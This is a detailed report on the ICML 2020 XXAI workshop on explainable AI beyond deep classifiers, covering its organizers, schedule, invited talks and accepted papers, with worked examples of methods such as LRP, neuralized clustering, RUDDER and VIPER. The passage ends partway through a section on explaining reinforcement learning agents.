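# XXAI: the ICML 2020 workshop on extending explainable AI beyond deep models and classifiers

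## Why the workshop was proposed, who organized it and what it called for

"XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers" was a one-day workshop on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the branch of machine learning concerned with making the behavior of models understandable to people. It was held online on 18 July 2020 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings. The organizers thought that researchers had learned to explain image classifiers with heatmaps, and that it was time to explain other models, in other forms and for other purposes. Some of the day's work went into an open-access book, *xxAI* (2022), which Holzinger, Goebel and four colleagues edited.

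### Models, explanations and heatmaps

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "boat" for a photograph. It learns from examples that people have labeled. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, so the training procedure has to find structure in the data alone, such as groups of similar documents or a measurement unlike the others. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") chooses a series of actions and receives rewards, often long after the actions that earned them.

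Many of the most successful models of the 2010s were deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computing units called neurons. Such a network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why it labeled a particular photograph a horse. Holzinger and colleagues sort methods for explaining models by timing and scope. Researchers compute a post-hoc explanation after ordinary training, without changing the model. A built-in (or "ante-hoc") explanation comes from a model designed to give one along with its answer, for example by following a decision tree or comparing the input with typical examples. In scope, a local explanation concerns a single output, such as the diagnosis for one scan, while a global explanation describes the whole model or some component of it, for instance by showing which images most strongly activate one neuron.

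Most of the research in the decade before the workshop was post-hoc, and the most active part of it was attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. When the features are pixels, researchers can draw the scores as a heatmap, a colored overlay on the image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Several of the workshop's talks and papers build on one attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder, Montavon, Klauschen, Müller and Samek introduced in 2015. It runs backward through a trained network. The output neuron starts with a "relevance" equal to the model's output score. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. In the basic rule, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives it, neuron *i* receives

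$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron *j*. The denominator sums all the contributions to neuron *j*, so the shares sum to one and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two neurons, A and B, between the inputs and the output. A weights the inputs by 3 and 1, giving 3 + 2 = 5. B weights them by 2 and 1, giving 2 + 2 = 4. The output is A plus half of B, which is 7. When relevance is passed backward from the output, A gets 5 of the 7 units and B gets 2. A's 5 units split into 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, and B's 2 units split evenly. The first input ends with 4 and the second with 3, which again adds up to 7. The smaller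 input matters more because its weights are larger.

The basic rule produces extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose that a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 3 and −2.9. They sum to 0.1, so the rule assigns them relevances of 30 and −29. The total is right, but such values would make a heatmap useless. The usual fix is to add a small constant, epsilon, that moves the denominator away from zero. With an epsilon of 0.1, the shares fall to 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance is lost. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes this loss as the rule absorbing relevance where the evidence is weak or contradictory. The user controls how much is absorbed by choosing epsilon. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) sets it at 0.001, which would barely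 change the 30 and −29 in this example.

Another rule, the "alpha-beta" rule in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), weights positive and negative contributions separately and preserves the total by requiring that alpha minus beta equal one. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so an LRP heatmap depends on the analyst's choices as well as the network. Under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

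### The field in early 2020

In their editorial, Holzinger and colleagues list the gatherings that led up to XXAI. The earliest workshop among them, "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?", took place in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another large machine learning conference. Müller and Samek were among its organizers. According to its abstract, the theory of interpretability was still missing and the practical usefulness of the methods "still needs to be demonstrated". The organizers turned the workshop into an edited Springer book in 2019, and XXAI later led to one too.

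The other entries show how far interest had spread. In 2019, ICLR hosted a workshop on debugging machine learning models, and ICCV, a computer vision conference, hosted one on explaining visual AI models. A tutorial series on interpretable computer vision had started at CVPR in 2018, and the CVPR organizers counted more than 1,000 attendees at its first two editions. The list also includes a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and a yearly explainable AI workshop at CD-MAKE, a conference on machine learning and knowledge extraction. The CD-MAKE workshop was aimed at an interdisciplinary audience, and its organizers wanted machine decisions that people could retrace and reproduce.

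The editors drew up this list two years after the event, and it leans toward meetings they had been involved in. It leaves out ICML's own series on human interpretability, which was in its fifth year in 2020. Still, the list is evidence that the complaint about explanation methods seeing too little practical use was already a few years old by 2020. Samek and Müller made the same plea for wider use in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

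### The organizers

ICML's *Workshops* listing has five organizers: Wojciech Samek, Andreas Holzinger, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon and Klaus-Robert Müller.

Samek led the machine learning group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, an applied research institute in Berlin. The announcement of his 2019 talk, CD-MAKE's *Keynote SAMEK*, listed applications of LRP to images, text, audio, video and brain signals, but the models were all neural networks. Müller was a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), with further posts at Korea University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The two had worked together on LRP from the start, and the project page that Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin maintain shows that they and their collaborators had begun to explain models other than classifiers before the workshop. In 2020, for example, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon published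 a way to explain anomaly detectors, which are unsupervised models.

Holzinger came from medical informatics, and the 2022 book lists him at the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna and the Medical University of Graz. He was interested in the people who receive explanations. In 2020 he and two co-authors published the System Causability Scale, which measures the quality of explanations. He uses "causability" to mean how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding. Fong, whom the book lists at Princeton University, worked on computer vision. In 2017 she and Andrea Vedaldi published an attribution method that perturbs parts of an image and records the effect on the output, and in 2018 they published a study of how groups of filters inside a network encode concepts. Moon was at Seoul National University when the book came out.

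Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta is not on ICML's list of the workshop's organizers. He is one of the six editors who write in the book's editorial that "we organized" the workshop, but ICML's list is better evidence, and it suggests that he joined for the book. He was also an editor of the Springer series in which the book appeared.

### The case for going beyond

The organizers began their abstract for ICML's *XXAI* workshop by saying that models had grown more complex and more accurate, often at the expense of interpretability. They credited XAI with important successes, naming "robust heatmap-based explanations of DNN [deep neural network] classifiers". They argued that, for applications, the field now had to move into new scenarios. They hoped the workshop would speed this up and lead people to use XAI more systematically to improve models. They also wanted to find out where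 current methods fell short and "what kind of theory of XAI is needed".

The word "robust" in the abstract's opening praise was generous. Holzinger and colleagues themselves later cited evaluation work that had exposed shortcomings in popular methods, some of it from 2018, such as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues. The abstract's closing wish for better methods and a theory fits that evidence more closely than the praise does.

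The organizers set three topics, each with examples.

"Explaining beyond DNN classifiers" covered random forests, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote, can be a classifier without being a neural network, while a reinforcement learning agent can use a deep network without classifying anything. The phrase "beyond deep models and classifiers" in the workshop's title covers both cases. Methods such as LRP are hard to extend to these models because LRP needs an output score to start from and layers of weighted sums to trace it back through. A forest has no such layers, and a model that sorts documents into clusters has no labeled class with a score to trace. An agent may have a score for each action, but a user may well want to know about the whole sequence of moves.

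Under "explaining beyond heatmaps," the organizers listed structured explanations, question-and-answer and dialog systems, and human-in-the-loop methods, in which a person takes part in the model's learning or decisions. A heatmap shows where in the input the evidence lay, but the viewer has to guess what about that region mattered and whether changing it would have altered the answer. Holzinger and colleagues give the example of medicine, where doctors need to ask "what-if" questions and an expert can sometimes supply context and tacit knowledge that the model lacks.

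"Explaining beyond explaining" meant using explanations to improve and verify models and algorithms and to gain insight. The organizers already had an example in Clever Hans predictors, models that get the right answers from an accidental cue in the data, such as a watermark on most pictures of horses. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Lapuschkin, Samek, Müller and colleagues had published a method for finding such predictors in 2019. If the test data has the same watermark, measuring accuracy will not reveal the fault, but a heatmap that highlights the watermark may. Engineers can then repair the model and measure whether it does better on pictures without the watermark, which is a firmer test of the explanation than whether it looks plausible.

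The workshop's call for papers no longer seems to be available online, so its deadlines, page limits, reviewing rules and policy on archival publication remain unknown. This report relies on the ICML abstract instead.

### Selection, and the workshop next door

The abstract is still worded as an application, with the organizers writing of "our planned workshop" and "our proposed XXAI workshop". ICML, which then still expected to hold its workshops at a convention center in Vienna, had asked for proposals by 14 February 2020 and promised decisions by 7 March. Proposals could run to two pages and had to include a rough timetable, the confirmed speakers, and a list of similar events at ICML and NeurIPS over the previous one or two years.

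ICML judged proposals on nine criteria: fit with the conference, potential impact, novelty, the quality of the abstract, confirmed speakers who covered the topic, the organizers' expertise, the diversity of organizers and speakers, room for contributed work, and open discussion. It wanted workshops to focus more on new ideas and open problems than its main program did. Novelty was presumably the hardest criterion to meet, since explainable AI already had several workshop series, and the words "extending" and "beyond" in the workshop's title bear directly on it.

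XXAI's scope overlapped with that of the Fifth Annual Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, which met the day before, on 17 July. In their surviving call for papers, that workshop's organizers, including Been Kim of Google Brain and Adrian Weller of Cambridge, invited work on interpretable unsupervised models, interpretability in reinforcement learning, and verifying and debugging systems. These topics cover most of "beyond DNN classifiers" and a good part of "beyond explaining". The organizers asked for papers of four to six pages by 22 June, promised decisions by 8 July, and planned non-archival proceedings so that authors could publish the same work elsewhere.

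The two workshops differed more in their starting points. The Human Interpretability organizers emphasized models designed to be understandable, such as rule lists and additive models, and the psychology of how people learn concepts. Their special focus for 2020 was interpretability in practice for lawyers, policymakers, doctors and finance experts, and they invited a speaker from Singapore's financial regulator and two who worked on law and technology. The XXAI organizers started from post-hoc explanation of neural networks and asked how far it could be extended. They explicitly named dialog systems and structured explanations, which the other call did not list separately. A third ICML workshop, *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery*, overlapped with XXAI's interest in "getting insights". It also met on 17 July and invited short papers from fields including physics, climate science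 and medicine.

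## The program of 18 July 2020 and its invited talks

### The day

The program included eight invited talks, plus talks and posters on the accepted papers. ICML's schedule no longer shows session names, only start times, but the numbered sessions fit those times closely. Each invited talk seems to have had 25 minutes, plus five more, presumably for questions. Contributed talks had 15 minutes, and each poster session ran for an hour and a half. Four entries lack a start time, so 9:00, 12:30, 1:00 and 1:30 below are inferred from the gaps.

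| Start (Vienna time) | Session |
|---|---|
| 8:45 AM | Opening remarks |
| 9:00, 9:30 | Invited talks 1 and 2 |
| 10:00, 10:15 | Contributed talks 1 and 2 |
| 10:30 | Poster session 1 |
| 12:00, 12:30, 1:00, 1:30, 2:00, 2:30 PM | Invited talks 3 to 8 |
| 3:00, 3:15 | Contributed talks 3 and 4 |
| 3:30 | Poster session 2 |
| 5:00 | Closing remarks |

Three of the eight invited talks are certain. The third was Grégoire Montavon's *XAI Beyond Classifiers* (2020), the fifth was Sepp Hochreiter's *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution*, and the eighth was Osbert Bastani's *Interpretable, Robust, and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The speakers and titles of the other five are unconfirmed. The later book is not reliable evidence of who spoke, since people could write a chapter without having given a talk. ICML lists Samek for the opening and closing remarks, but it also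 lists him for talks that other people gave.

Three of the contributed talks are known. Sun and colleagues' *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention* was first, Anders and colleagues' *XAI for Analyzing and Unlearning Spurious Correlations in ImageNet* was third, and Yau and colleagues' *What did you think would happen?* was fourth. Sun's paper was also one of five in *Poster Session 1*, held in two parallel Zoom rooms, and the other two were among the fifteen in *Poster Session 2*, held in five. If speakers always showed their posters in the session after their talk, the unidentified second talk was on one of the other four papers in *Poster Session 1*.

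Recordings of at least two invited talks are online, but it is unclear whether the speakers gave the talks live or recorded them beforehand, and whether the audience asked questions aloud or in writing.

### The date and the place

The title page of *xxAI* and Fraunhofer's record of the event both list the workshop in Vienna on 18 July 2020. The location comes from ICML's original plan to meet at the Messe Wien congress center, which it abandoned because of COVID-19. The book's publisher presumably kept the conference's official location.

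The workshop probably took place on Friday 17 July 2020, rather than 18 July. The recordings of Hochreiter's and Bastani's talks are both dated 17 July. ICML's list of workshops, which is ordered by starting time, places XXAI between a workshop on graph learning and one on audio. The graph workshop began that Friday at 8:40 AM Vienna time (ICML, *Overview*, 2020). The audio workshop began at 0:05 AM Pacific time (ICML, *Workshops Fri*), which is 9:05 AM in Vienna. XXAI's 8:45 start fits between them if its schedule is in Vienna time, the zone that ICML (2020) used for its main program.

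XXAI is missing from both ICML's *Workshops Fri* and *Workshops Sat* lists because they use Pacific time, and 8:45 on Friday morning in Vienna was still Thursday evening in California. The graph workshop is missing from the Friday list too. If Friday is right, XXAI met on the same day as the Human Interpretability workshop, not the day after. That workshop opened at 10 AM Vienna time, so anyone interested in both would have had to choose between them for most of the day.

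### Montavon: turning a clustering model into a network

Montavon, a researcher at TU Berlin and one of the inventors of LRP, spoke about explaining unsupervised models. A biologist who has clustered thousands of cells may want to know which genes put a particular cell in its group, but LRP does not work directly on a clustering model. Montavon proposed finding "neural network equivalents of these models" without retraining, a step he and his collaborators call "neuralization".

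The k-means algorithm is the easiest case. It represents each cluster by a center, or centroid, and assigns every point to the nearest one. A natural score for the decision to put point $x$ in cluster $c$ is how much farther away the closest rival centroid is, in squared distance:

$$f_c(x) = \min_{k \neq c}\left(\|x-\mu_k\|^2 - \|x-\mu_c\|^2\right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centroid of the chosen cluster and $\mu_k$ that of a rival. The score is positive exactly when k-means assigns $x$ to $c$. When the squares are multiplied out, the terms in $\|x\|^2$ cancel, and each difference becomes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

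$$w_k^\top x + b_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k), \qquad b_k = \|\mu_k\|^2-\|\mu_c\|^2$$

That is an ordinary layer of neurons, one for each of the other clusters, and a second layer takes the minimum of their outputs. The weights are computed directly from the centroids, so the network makes the same assignments as the original model for every input.

With centroids at (0,0) and (4,0), the point (1,3) has a squared distance of 1 + 9 = 10 to the first and 9 + 9 = 18 to the second, so it belongs to the first cluster with a score of 18 − 10 = 8. The network has weights of −8 and 0 and a constant of 16, which give the same score, −8 + 16 = 8. All of the score comes from the first feature, because the point is equally far from both centroids along the second.

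LRP's basic rule, which multiplies each input by its weight, would give the first feature −8 and leave 16 with the constant. This is a poor explanation because it suggests that the first feature counted against the assignment. The rule measures inputs from zero, which has no special meaning for the choice between two clusters. The halfway point between the centroids, (2,0), is a better reference because the score there is zero. Measured from that point, the first feature contributes (1 − 2) × (−8) = 8 and the second contributes nothing.

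Adding a third centroid at (0,7) leaves the point in the first cluster, but the new cluster becomes the closest alternative, at a squared distance of 17. The score falls to 7, all of it now from the second feature. The explanation therefore shows why the point is in this cluster rather than the next best one, and it can change completely when another cluster appears. A softer minimum makes the change less abrupt by spreading the relevance over several close alternatives.

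Anomaly detectors can be rewritten in a similar way. Many of them compare a new point with stored examples $u_j$ of normal data and give it a high score if it is far from all of them:

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \sum_j \alpha_j \, e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ set how much each example counts, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. The first layer of the equivalent network computes squared distances, and the second takes a soft minimum of them. If the normal examples are (0,0) and (4,0), and both $\gamma$ and the weights are 1, the point (1,3) has a score of almost exactly 10, its squared distance to the nearer example. The second feature, which had no bearing on the choice between the original two clusters, accounts for 9 of the 10 and so is the main reason the point looks unusual.

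This approach is appealing because it explains the model people actually use. A common alternative is to train a separate network to imitate the clusters and explain that network instead, but the explanation may then describe the network's mistakes. Even an exact equivalent does not give a unique explanation, because the analyst still chooses the score and the reference point, and other scores that produce the same clusters could divide the credit differently.

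### Hochreiter: crediting the actions that earned a reward

Hochreiter, of Johannes Kepler University Linz, is best known as a co-inventor of the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. He spoke about credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. For example, an agent that wins a game after 500 moves receives a single reward for all of them. Hochreiter pointed out that XAI researchers face much the same problem when they try to find what in the input caused a model's output.

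His group's method, RUDDER, trains a model, usually an LSTM, to predict an episode's total reward (its "return") from what has happened so far. When an action changes the prediction, RUDDER gives the agent that change as an immediate reward. In its simplest form,

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the predicted return after step $t$. Suppose that a treasure is worth 10, that the agent needs a key to reach it, and that agents starting from this position succeed one time in five. The prediction before the first move is then 2.

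| Step | Event | Original reward | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a side room | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0 | 7 | +5 |
| 3 | Strays toward a trap | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | Unlocks the door | 0 | 9 | +3 |
| 5 | Takes the treasure | 10 | 10 | +1 |

The new rewards sum to 8, and adding the starting prediction of 2 gives the full 10. The agent learns at step 2, without waiting for the treasure, that picking up the key was a good move. A person reading the last column can also see roughly how the game was won.

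Hochreiter described the ideal redistribution as one with "zero expected future reward". In the table, the prediction is 7 after the agent picks up the key, so the agent will succeed 70% of the time and gain another 3, and fail 30% of the time and lose 7. These outcomes average to zero (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7), so picking up the key has already received all the credit it is due. Hochreiter argued that people understand a strategy best in this form, when no action has hidden consequences still to come.

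The method depends on a good predictor, but an LSTM needs many episodes to become one, and successful episodes are rare in hard tasks. Align-RUDDER therefore replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related genes or proteins share. It first groups similar situations into "events" and then aligns a few successful demonstrations. Suppose one player gathers wood, builds a table, makes a pickaxe and mines stone. A second does the same but explores after gathering wood, and a third stops to eat. Alignment leaves gaps for the exploring and eating and keeps the four shared events in order. A new episode earns a reward whenever its next step makes it match this common pattern better. The pattern is also a readable summary of the strategy, which is the "strategy extraction" in the talk's title.

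Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, including Hochreiter, tested the method in *Align-RUDDER* (2022). With few demonstrations, it learned faster than competing methods in grid worlds with several rooms, where the reward came only at the end. In Minecraft, the agent mined a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools and materials, but it did not succeed often. These results are indirect evidence about explanation. The redistributed rewards helped the agent learn, which would be unlikely if they marked the wrong events, but the experiments did not measure whether a person understands the agent better.

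An action can also predict a reward without causing it. Hochreiter spoke of crediting "those actions that caused a reward", but in the table, credit goes to whatever changed the forecast. If the training episodes come from players of mixed ability, and the good players happen to jump at the start, a jump will raise the predicted return without contributing to the actual return. Alignment has a similar weakness, because a habit that all the demonstrators share looks like part of the strategy. Alignment also needs demonstrations that follow broadly the same plan. If half the players buy the pickaxe and half make it, someone has to separate the two groups before the common pattern is of much use.

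### Bastani: policies that can be checked

Montavon turned a simple model into a network to explain it, whereas Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to replace the network with something simple. In reinforcement learning, Bastani argued for policies (the rules by which agents pick their actions) in the form of decision trees, finite-state machines and programs. According to Bastani, these are easier for people to understand and debug, cope better with unfamiliar environments, and are easier to verify formally. Verifying a policy formally means proving that it behaves properly in every situation within some range, including untested ones.

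A toy example shows why a tree helps. A cart must stay within 2 meters of the middle of a track. Its policy has one branch, which moves the cart 1 meter left if it is to the right of the middle and 1 meter right otherwise. Wind can push the cart up to half a meter either way at each step. Whether the cart starts a step between 0 and 2 or between −2 and 0, it ends between −1.5 and 1.5. This is within the allowed range, so the same argument applies to every later step. Two short calculations are therefore enough to show that the cart stays in range from any allowed starting point, for any number of steps.

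A larger tree needs more of these calculations, one for each path through its branches, but a computer can do them. A neural network is harder because, in the most common kind, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 100 neurons have 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) conceivable combinations. Most never occur, and verification tools can rule out many at once, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

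Bastani acknowledged that structured policies are hard to learn. Networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, whereas a branch of a tree or a line of a program is either added or not. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama got around this by training a network first and then training a tree to imitate it. Training the tree only on the network's recorded games is not enough, because the tree will make small mistakes and reach positions that the network never did. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore has the tree play, labels each position with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree.

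VIPER also gives more weight to positions where a mistake would matter more. The network can estimate the return that follows from each action, and a position's weight is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. If the best action has an estimated return of 10 and the worst 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst has an estimated return of 0, the weight is 10. A small tree cannot copy all of the network's decisions, so the weighting favors those where an error would lower the return most.

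The resulting trees performed as well as the networks they imitated in all three of the paper's main tests. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a version of Atari Pong, they proved that small disturbances to the input would not change the tree's action. In that game, the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles as numbers. A tree working from raw pixels would be much larger and probably unreadable, so the approach needs a person or another model to turn the image into meaningful quantities first.

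State machines add memory, which makes them suited to repetitive tasks. To leave a tight parking space, a driver goes forward until close to the car in front, reverses until close to the car behind, and repeats this until there is room to pull out. A machine with a "forward" state and a "reverse" state can express that rule, which still works in a tighter space that needs more repetitions. Inala, Bastani and colleagues learned such policies in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (2020), using a teacher that adjusts its solutions so that the state machine can imitate them. Unlike ordinary neural network policies, the learned machines generalized to new environments that required more repetitions than the training ones. This is good evidence for Bastani's claim about unfamiliar environments, although repetition was the right answer in these tasks.

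Such a proof covers only the extracted policy, not the network it came from, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree. The proof also assumes that the environment is described correctly. In the cart example, a cart that starts in the middle moves 1 meter right. A gust that pushed it another 1.5 meters right would leave it 2.5 meters from the middle, beyond the limit that the two calculations were supposed to guarantee.

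## The accepted papers

The two poster sessions included 20 accepted papers. The first five rows of the table come from Samek's page for the morning session, and the rest come from the afternoon page. The last two columns show this report's classification, not the organizers'.

| Authors | Paper | Model explained | Extension it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention | Image captioning network | Beyond DNN classifiers |
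| Sun and colleagues | Explain and Improve: Cross-Domain-Few-Shot-Learning Using Explanations | Image classifier trained on few examples | Beyond explaining |
| Manupriya and colleagues | SEA-NN: Submodular Ensembled Attribution for Neural Networks | Neural network classifier | None |
| Macdonald and colleagues | Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard | Neural network classifier | None |
| Molnar and colleagues | Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models | Predictive models in general | Beyond DNN classifiers |
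| Bhatt and colleagues | Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders | No particular model | Beyond heatmaps |
| Karimi and colleagues | Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge: a probabilistic approach | Classifier | Beyond heatmaps |
| Wang and colleagues | Towards Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations | Classifier | Beyond heatmaps |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neural Additive Models: Interpretable Machine Learning with Neural Nets | Additive neural network | Beyond heatmaps |
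| Alaniz and colleagues | Learning Decision Trees Recurrently through Communication | Decision-tree classifier | Beyond heatmaps |
| Anders and colleagues | XAI for Analyzing and Unlearning Spurious Correlations in ImageNet | Image classifier | Beyond explaining |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Explainable k-Means Clustering: Theory and Practice | Clustering model | Beyond DNN classifiers |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | Leveraging Simple Model Predictions for Enhancing its Performance | Simple classifier, such as a decision tree | Beyond explaining |
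| Brophy and Lowd | TREX: Tree-Ensemble Representer-Point Explanations | Tree ensemble | Beyond DNN classifiers |
| Lin and colleagues | Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions | Reinforcement learning agent | Beyond DNN classifiers |
| Yau and colleagues | What Did You Think Would Happen? Explaining Agent Behaviour through Intended Outcomes | Reinforcement learning agent | Beyond DNN classifiers |
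| Danesh and colleagues | Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks | Reinforcement learning agent with memory | Beyond DNN classifiers |
| Quint and colleagues | Contrastive Attribution with Feature Visualization | Image classifier | Beyond heatmaps |
| Zhao | Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations | Image classifier | Beyond heatmaps |
| Chrysos and colleagues | Unsupervised Controllable Generation with Self-Training | Image generator | Beyond DNN classifiers |

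Six of the 20 papers explain something other than a classifier, a modest share for a workshop with "beyond deep models and classifiers" in its title. Three of the six are about reinforcement learning agents, and the others are about a captioning network, a clustering model and an image generator. Of the other 14 papers, 12 are mainly about classifiers and two are about models in general.

Eight papers fit best under "beyond DNN classifiers", seven under "beyond heatmaps" and three under "beyond explaining". Some placements are debatable, since the captioning paper, for example, also goes beyond heatmaps. None of the titles suggests a dialog system, although the organizers had explicitly asked for them. Two papers fit no topic. SEA-NN is about conventional attribution, and Macdonald's paper is theory, which the organizers wanted but had not made a topic.

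All four contributed talks came from this list. Sun, Anders and Yau each gave one, and the second talk was Karimi and colleagues' *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, on advising people how to reverse a model's decision about them. Its poster was in the afternoon session, so speakers did not always show their posters right after their talks.

Several papers also reached the main program of a large conference. *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2020), presented at ICML, describes a method that uses a complex model's predictions to reweight the training data for a simple one. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at NeurIPS, describes training a separate small network for each input feature and adding up the outputs, so that an analyst can plot each feature's effect as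 a curve.

### Explaining the words of a caption

A captioning network describes a picture one word at a time, using both the image and the words it has already produced. Many such networks have an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each region of the image before each word. Researchers often draw these weights as a heatmap and treat it as an explanation. The heatmap leaves out the influence of earlier words, so it will not show when a network produces "field" mostly because "in the grass in a" came before it.

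Sun and colleagues adapted LRP to trace the score of one word back to both the image pixels and every earlier word. Positive relevance marks the pixels and words that support the prediction, and negative relevance marks those that oppose it. Attention complicates this because the network multiplies image features by weights that it computes from the image and text. They treat these weights as fixed numbers and pass relevance only to the weighted features. This keeps the method simple, but the result does not explain why the network attended to one region rather than another.

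In the longer version of *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the network depended on the highlighted inputs. For each of about 15,000 words in each of two networks, they deleted the three most relevant earlier words and measured the change in the word's probability. Deletions chosen by LRP lowered the probability more often, and by more, than those chosen by gradient-based methods or at random. For images, they masked the 20 most relevant patches and generated a new caption with one of the networks. The object's name disappeared more often when LRP or another high-resolution method had chosen the patches than when attention had.

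According to the workshop abstract, LRP matches object locations more precisely than attention. The longer paper qualifies this claim. Its full experiments measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. The high-resolution methods were "comparable or higher", except on the network with eight parallel attention mechanisms, or "heads". For that network, the researchers scored each method by its best head, which makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a user would not know in advance which head to look at.

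The paper also covers "hallucinated" words, which name things that are not in the picture. A network may call every snowboarder a man because most snowboarders in its training captions were men. A word with little support from the image may be hallucinated. The abstract presents LRP as a way to identify such words, but Sun and colleagues later wrote that it could "weakly differentiate" them from correct ones. They still found it useful in training. They strengthened the features that supported a predicted word, weakened those that opposed it and trained the network to predict again from the result. Precision on common object words improved without extra labeling, and overall caption quality held steady.

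The paper appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022. Two years later, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the attention computation instead of treating the attention weights as constants.

### Clusters from a small tree

Montavon's talk was about explaining an existing clustering, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues changed the clustering to make it easy to explain. They used a decision tree with one leaf per cluster, in which each branch compares a single feature with a threshold, such as "older than 40". With five clusters, a person needs at most four such comparisons to see why a point is in its cluster.

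The drawback is that some points end up in the wrong cluster. Suppose that k-means has found centers at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and that the tree splits the data where the first feature equals 2. The point (1, 3.5) is closer to the second center, at a squared distance of 9.25, but the tree assigns it to the first, at 13.25. K-means is meant to minimize the sum of these squared distances over all points, so the question is how much a tree must increase that sum.

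The main-program version, *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020), shows that standard algorithms for growing decision trees can produce arbitrarily bad clusterings, and presents an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. At each branch, it considers the thresholds that separate at least two of the remaining centers and picks the one that separates the fewest points from their own center. For *k* clusters, the total squared distance from points to their centers is at most a constant times *k*² that of the best unrestricted k-means clustering. For k-medians, which adds up plain distances, the factor is a constant times *k*. Neither bound depends on the number of points or features, and no earlier algorithm had such a guarantee.

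Other researchers soon improved the bounds. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues found that the exact worst-case factor for k-medians is 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)), or about 3.8 for ten clusters. They also lowered the k-means factor to little more than *k*.

Users who find the loss too large have other options. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) allows the tree more leaves than there are clusters, which improves the clusters but lengthens the explanations. *How to Find a Good Explanation for Clustering?* (Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues, 2022) sets aside a small number of outliers so that a tree can reproduce the rest of the clustering exactly.

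### What an agent expected to happen

Many reinforcement learning agents store a "Q-value", an estimate of the total future reward, for each action in each situation. Yau and colleagues proved that no general method can recover the outcome a Q-value is based on after ordinary training.

In blackjack, for example, suppose that a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that the Q-value for taking another card is −0.2. After taking a card, the agent may have won 40% of the time and lost 60%, or it may have won 20%, drawn 40% and lost 40%. Both records give −0.2, so they can't be told apart from the stored Q-value.

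The remedy is to record the outcomes during training. Alongside the Q-values, the agent keeps a second table, *H*, of the situations and actions it expects to come across later. After each step, it updates the table by the same kind of rule that it uses for the Q-values:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a') - H(s,a)\right)$$

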